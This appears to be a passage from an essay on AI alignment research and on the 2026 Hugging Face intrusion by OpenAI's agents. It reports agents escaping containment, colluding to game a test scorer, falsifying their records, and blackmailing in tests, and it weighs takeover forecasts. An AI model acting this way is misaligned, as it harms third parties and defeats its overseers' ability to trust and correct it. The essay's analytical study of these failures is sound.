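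| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

On these tests, training on advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like dilemmas. More importantly, the test-like training did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits that the researchers had kept separate from the training, whereas the model trained on advice did better on an automated assessment of many kinds of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider the test-like training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

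Anthropic had used such training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. When preparing the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through further training.

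OpenAI had less success with a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which reports on training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference on realistic tests of chat and tool use. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not contradict each other, but a developer could not safely assume that Anthropic's method would work elsewhere.

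Removing bad examples can fail as well. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models that learn from answers written by another model, the teacher. For some sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed a tendency to blackmail, but deleting those questions and their answers did not. The model was evidently also learning the tendency from other, harmless-looking examples, which the researchers could not identify.

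In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Most of these results fit that description, but the advice experiment does not. Kutasov and colleagues could tell which method carried over because they had other situations to test it in. They worked mainly on small and medium-sized models, and they say they have no systematic evidence of how well the methods will work as models become more capable. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

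### Using each generation to align the next

If lessons carry over better between similar systems than between very different ones, developers might cross a large gap in many small steps, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Carlsmith argued for this in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He hopes for a period in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly speed up safety research but too weak to disempower humanity. He thinks people should try to lengthen that period by restraining the growth of AI abilities, and use it to get as much safety work as possible out of the systems they have.

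He wants much of that work to go into studying how an AI's behaviour carries over to new situations. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes that developers first get an AI to follow instructions where it has no real chance of going rogue, and make sure it isn't merely pretending. They would then study how it behaves in new situations until they could justifiably trust it in dangerous ones, where its instructions would have to rule out going rogue. Carlsmith accepts Yudkowsky's point that nobody can safely rehearse the critical try, and relies on a science of generalisation to make up for it. The experiments on Claude are early work towards such a science, and AIs working as researchers could run many more of them than people can.

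AI systems can already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is direct evidence that the methods transfer to larger models, though only modestly larger ones.

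Each of the ten faults had a public test with an objective score. Much alignment research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether the work is good. Cotra's problem then returns, because an AI doing the research can learn to produce work that looks good to its judges. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups falsely convinced AI reviewers that the systems had accomplished something. This occasionally happened even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for. If such a mistake got into the next generation's training, that generation might be worse at catching the same mistake.

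Carlsmith recognises this danger. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he treats evaluation as a central difficulty and expects experimental work to be easier to check than conceptual work. He would start with the experiments and use the findings to evaluate the conceptual work.

Barak is more doubtful. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he writes that an "AI scientist" will not solve the problem for us. He does not expect safety to depend on one brilliant idea that a clever enough machine could supply, and he thinks people must keep working on it as they build and use AI. The results from automated research so far are compatible with his view. Claude's agents found better remedies for the ten faults than people did, but people had already noticed those faults and learned to measure them.

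## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: a test of warning shots

Iteration also requires people to act on the failures they notice. A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure that shows a larger danger and could prompt a response. Researchers had long disagreed about whether any warning shots would come before an AI catastrophe and whether anyone would respond to them. The best test of these forecasts so far was the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

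### What people expected

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as a "fire alarm" for advanced AI. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three, apparently because each student saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. With AI, he expected that some people would see signs of danger while others saw nothing unusual, and that they would never agree it was time to act.

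Barak was more hopeful about the warnings themselves. In a 2025 online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he predicted a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. If alignment was failing, he expected the harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially, as its abilities do, so people would see many bad outcomes well before extinction. But he did not assume that people would respond, because they might explain away every failure and so miss many chances to act.

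Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that progress would be fairly continuous but very fast. He did not expect any company to catch an AI that had already schemed against it and taken over its datacenter, or won its leaders' trust, before another AI did so successfully. If companies did catch such AIs repeatedly, he said, people would have several chances to learn to control AIs that powerful, though the lessons might not apply to stronger ones.

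One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about AIs with hidden goals was more pessimistic. He expected that models would get better at recognising tests and developers would train away whatever misbehaviour they saw, so visible misbehaviour would fall to zero and everyone would mistake this for progress.

### The intrusion and the signs before it

In July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack, some of the company's agents left the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

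Related behaviour had begun in May, when agents started communicating with one another in ways OpenAI had not expected, according to its technical report. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. Mint Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) records that OpenAI's repairs failed once testing resumed.

People had given warnings too. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

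So smaller failures came before the large one, but OpenAI did not learn enough from them to prevent it. Unexpected messages between agents are easier to dismiss than an engine that stops in flight, especially when a release date is approaching.

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July and reported it to the police before knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) complain that OpenAI was still only partly open about the attack, and that people learned in August how much worse things had been.

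They learned it from an outside investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, worked together on the attack. Most were seeking information about the test's automated scorer so that they could cheat without being marked down. Some also falsified records of what they were doing. The investigators discovered this only on the second-to-last day of their work, and found it in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

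This made the failure harder to learn from than a plane crash, because a broken engine does not alter the flight recorder. The material was also far too extensive for people to read unaided, and the AI agents that helped analyse it repeatedly left out evidence and expressed too much confidence, according to Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigation covered a single week, so Cotra could not rule out that agents altered the records further after that.

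### Bad containment or misaligned agents

LeCun blames the engineers. He told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable", that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". There is good evidence for the first claim, because precautions that OpenAI already had might well have stopped the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test what the models could really do, and it later concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe.

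OpenAI had asked its agents to do well on a test, and they attacked another company to do it, which nobody had intended. The incident was therefore a failure of alignment as well as of containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. By November, OpenAI was also saying that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

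Cotra had studied this type of failure for years, but the intrusion still surprised her. She had assumed a few agents had each broken out on their own to steal the answers to their tasks. She now calls it a major warning shot. She says it feels more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, and she is not sure people will get another warning before it is too late. The 50% is an impression, and the remaining half could be much harder than the first. Her surprise is more informative, because it shows that even a specialist who expected trouble had underestimated how well the agents would cooperate.

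In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares argues that people must heed the warning signs immediately. He and Yudkowsky also describe the July attack as part of a sequence in which agents first reached the internet in May, became much more active there in June and hacked companies in July. This looks a lot like the series of growing failures that Barak predicted, but such warnings are also consistent with Soares and Yudkowsky's argument about the critical try.

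The economist Joshua Gans changed his mind. He had been optimistic, and had argued that people should wait for evidence of real harm before restraining AI, because a dangerous AI would first have to become powerful and probably very useful. He promised to take the evidence seriously when it came. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that the evidence has come much faster than he imagined, and that there are no good options for dealing with it.

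Gans's old position resembles LeCun's remark that if an AI turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it." Both depend on people recognising the evidence, and Gans and LeCun have now disagreed about the same event. Aviation regulators avoided much of this trouble by setting limits on engine shutdowns in advance, so when an airline's engines exceeded the limit, nobody had to argue about whether that was evidence of a safety problem.

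### How the forecasts did

Barak's forecast has been the most accurate so far. The intrusion was a visible failure, and Cotra considers it far more severe than any misalignment incident made public before it. It does not establish that harm from AI grows exponentially, since one large incident after several small ones fits many patterns. Barak's worry that people would explain failures away also looks reasonable, given how executives at his own company reportedly treated the early warnings.

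Kokotajlo's forecast is harder to score. OpenAI's agents broke the company's rules, attacked some of its infrastructure and reached another company before people stopped them. That is closer to the kind of incident he thought would not happen than many people would have guessed in 2025. But the agents did not take over a datacenter or win the trust of OpenAI's leaders, and they were trying to get a better test result, not control of the company. He has arguably not been wrong yet, but there may be more room for survivable failures than he allowed. The prediction that visible misbehaviour would disappear has clearly not come true so far.

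Many people, including OpenAI, called the intrusion a warning shot. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees asked the United States to help pace AI progress, which he places "after the warning shots". Making such a request is easier alongside a thousand colleagues than alone, and making it easier is much of what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm is for.

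Still, people did not agree on what to do. LeCun was not worried, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. The AI industry published a joint letter calling for stronger cyber defences but, as Gans observes, not for slower AI development. Yudkowsky was right that a dramatic event would not settle the argument, though the intrusion moved more people than his comparison with the smoke-filled room might suggest.

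### A failure by AI that could not have won

The July agents could not have overpowered humanity, so running them was not a critical try, and nothing they did could have confirmed or refuted Yudkowsky's central claim. Even perfect behaviour would not have shown how AIs would act once they could overpower humanity, just as Bob's good conduct as a mock dictator would not show how he would act with real power.

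The July intrusion bears on whether misaligned AIs will hide until they can win. These agents did not wait, but they were trying to get a good score on the test in front of them, and waiting would not have helped. It could help an AI that wanted lasting power a great deal. The intrusion is therefore good evidence that AIs that cheat for immediate rewards will reveal themselves early, but weak evidence about AIs with longer plans. Barak's optimism depends on those AIs slipping up early too.

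Barak had discussed this in 2025 with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later worked on the investigation. Greenblatt asked him to suppose that AIs with hidden goals were allied, and that each was willing to let a later one take over. Any AI clever enough to hide would then wait. Researchers could reliably study only the AIs too weak to hide, which might differ from the dangerous ones in important ways. Barak doubted that a model would identify with its successors strongly enough to wait for them. He also thought that if many copies of an AI were each deciding whether to escape, people would detect some of them.

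The intrusion gives each of them some support. Cotra found that agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks, and that some risked failing so that the rest could learn from it. AIs therefore seem to cooperate more readily than one might have hoped, which is also a problem for plans that use some AIs to guard against others. But hundreds of agents acting together left a great deal of evidence, and people caught them. The agents were also helping others that were taking similar tests at the same time, rather than waiting for a stronger successor.

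The repairs may be more informative than the attack, because they can show how well lessons transfer. The fix from early July failed almost at once against the kind of agents it was meant to stop. But it changed security rather than the models' training, so its failure is little evidence about alignment methods. A better test will be whether OpenAI's later corrections still work on models stronger than those that attacked Hugging Face.

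### Whether the response is fast enough

OpenAI promised better protections as soon as it admitted responsibility (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). In its August technical report, it planned to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its models' written reasoning more widely, put more effort into alignment during training and testing, and centralize its incident response. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, and it had temporarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

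These corrections are serious and address the causes that OpenAI identified. Monitoring written reasoning is the one least certain to last, given Google's accidental penalty and how much newer models can do without writing out their reasoning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In a September essay, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

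In that second essay, from November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The delay came four months after the most famous warning shot in the field, but it isn't a clear case of a warning shot causing a slowdown, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

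AI abilities were growing quickly in the meantime. METR measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months, which gives the following growth over the periods that matter here.

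| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the first related behaviour in May to the intrusion | about 2 months | 1.5 times |
| From the intrusion to the announcement of Anthropic's delay | about 4.6 months | 2.4 times |
| Anthropic's delay | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Experience the FAA required before allowing 120-minute flights | 12 months | 10 times |

The time-horizon figures give an idea of how different the next models may be by the time people have diagnosed a failure, argued about it and changed their plans. Jet engines did not become ten times as capable in the year an airline spent gaining experience with them. Time horizons do not measure danger, however, and a lesson about alignment does not become obsolete just because models can do longer tasks.

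In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Such a small effect is plausible because other companies keep training and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic learns about alignment during the delay, and a useful discovery could be worth more than the lost time. But a delay by one company gives everyone very little extra time to learn from what happened in July.

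Amodei seems to accept this, since his November essay also outlines legislation for all frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. Such a law could provide months of extra time, compared with days if only one company held back, provided that developers abroad slowed down too.
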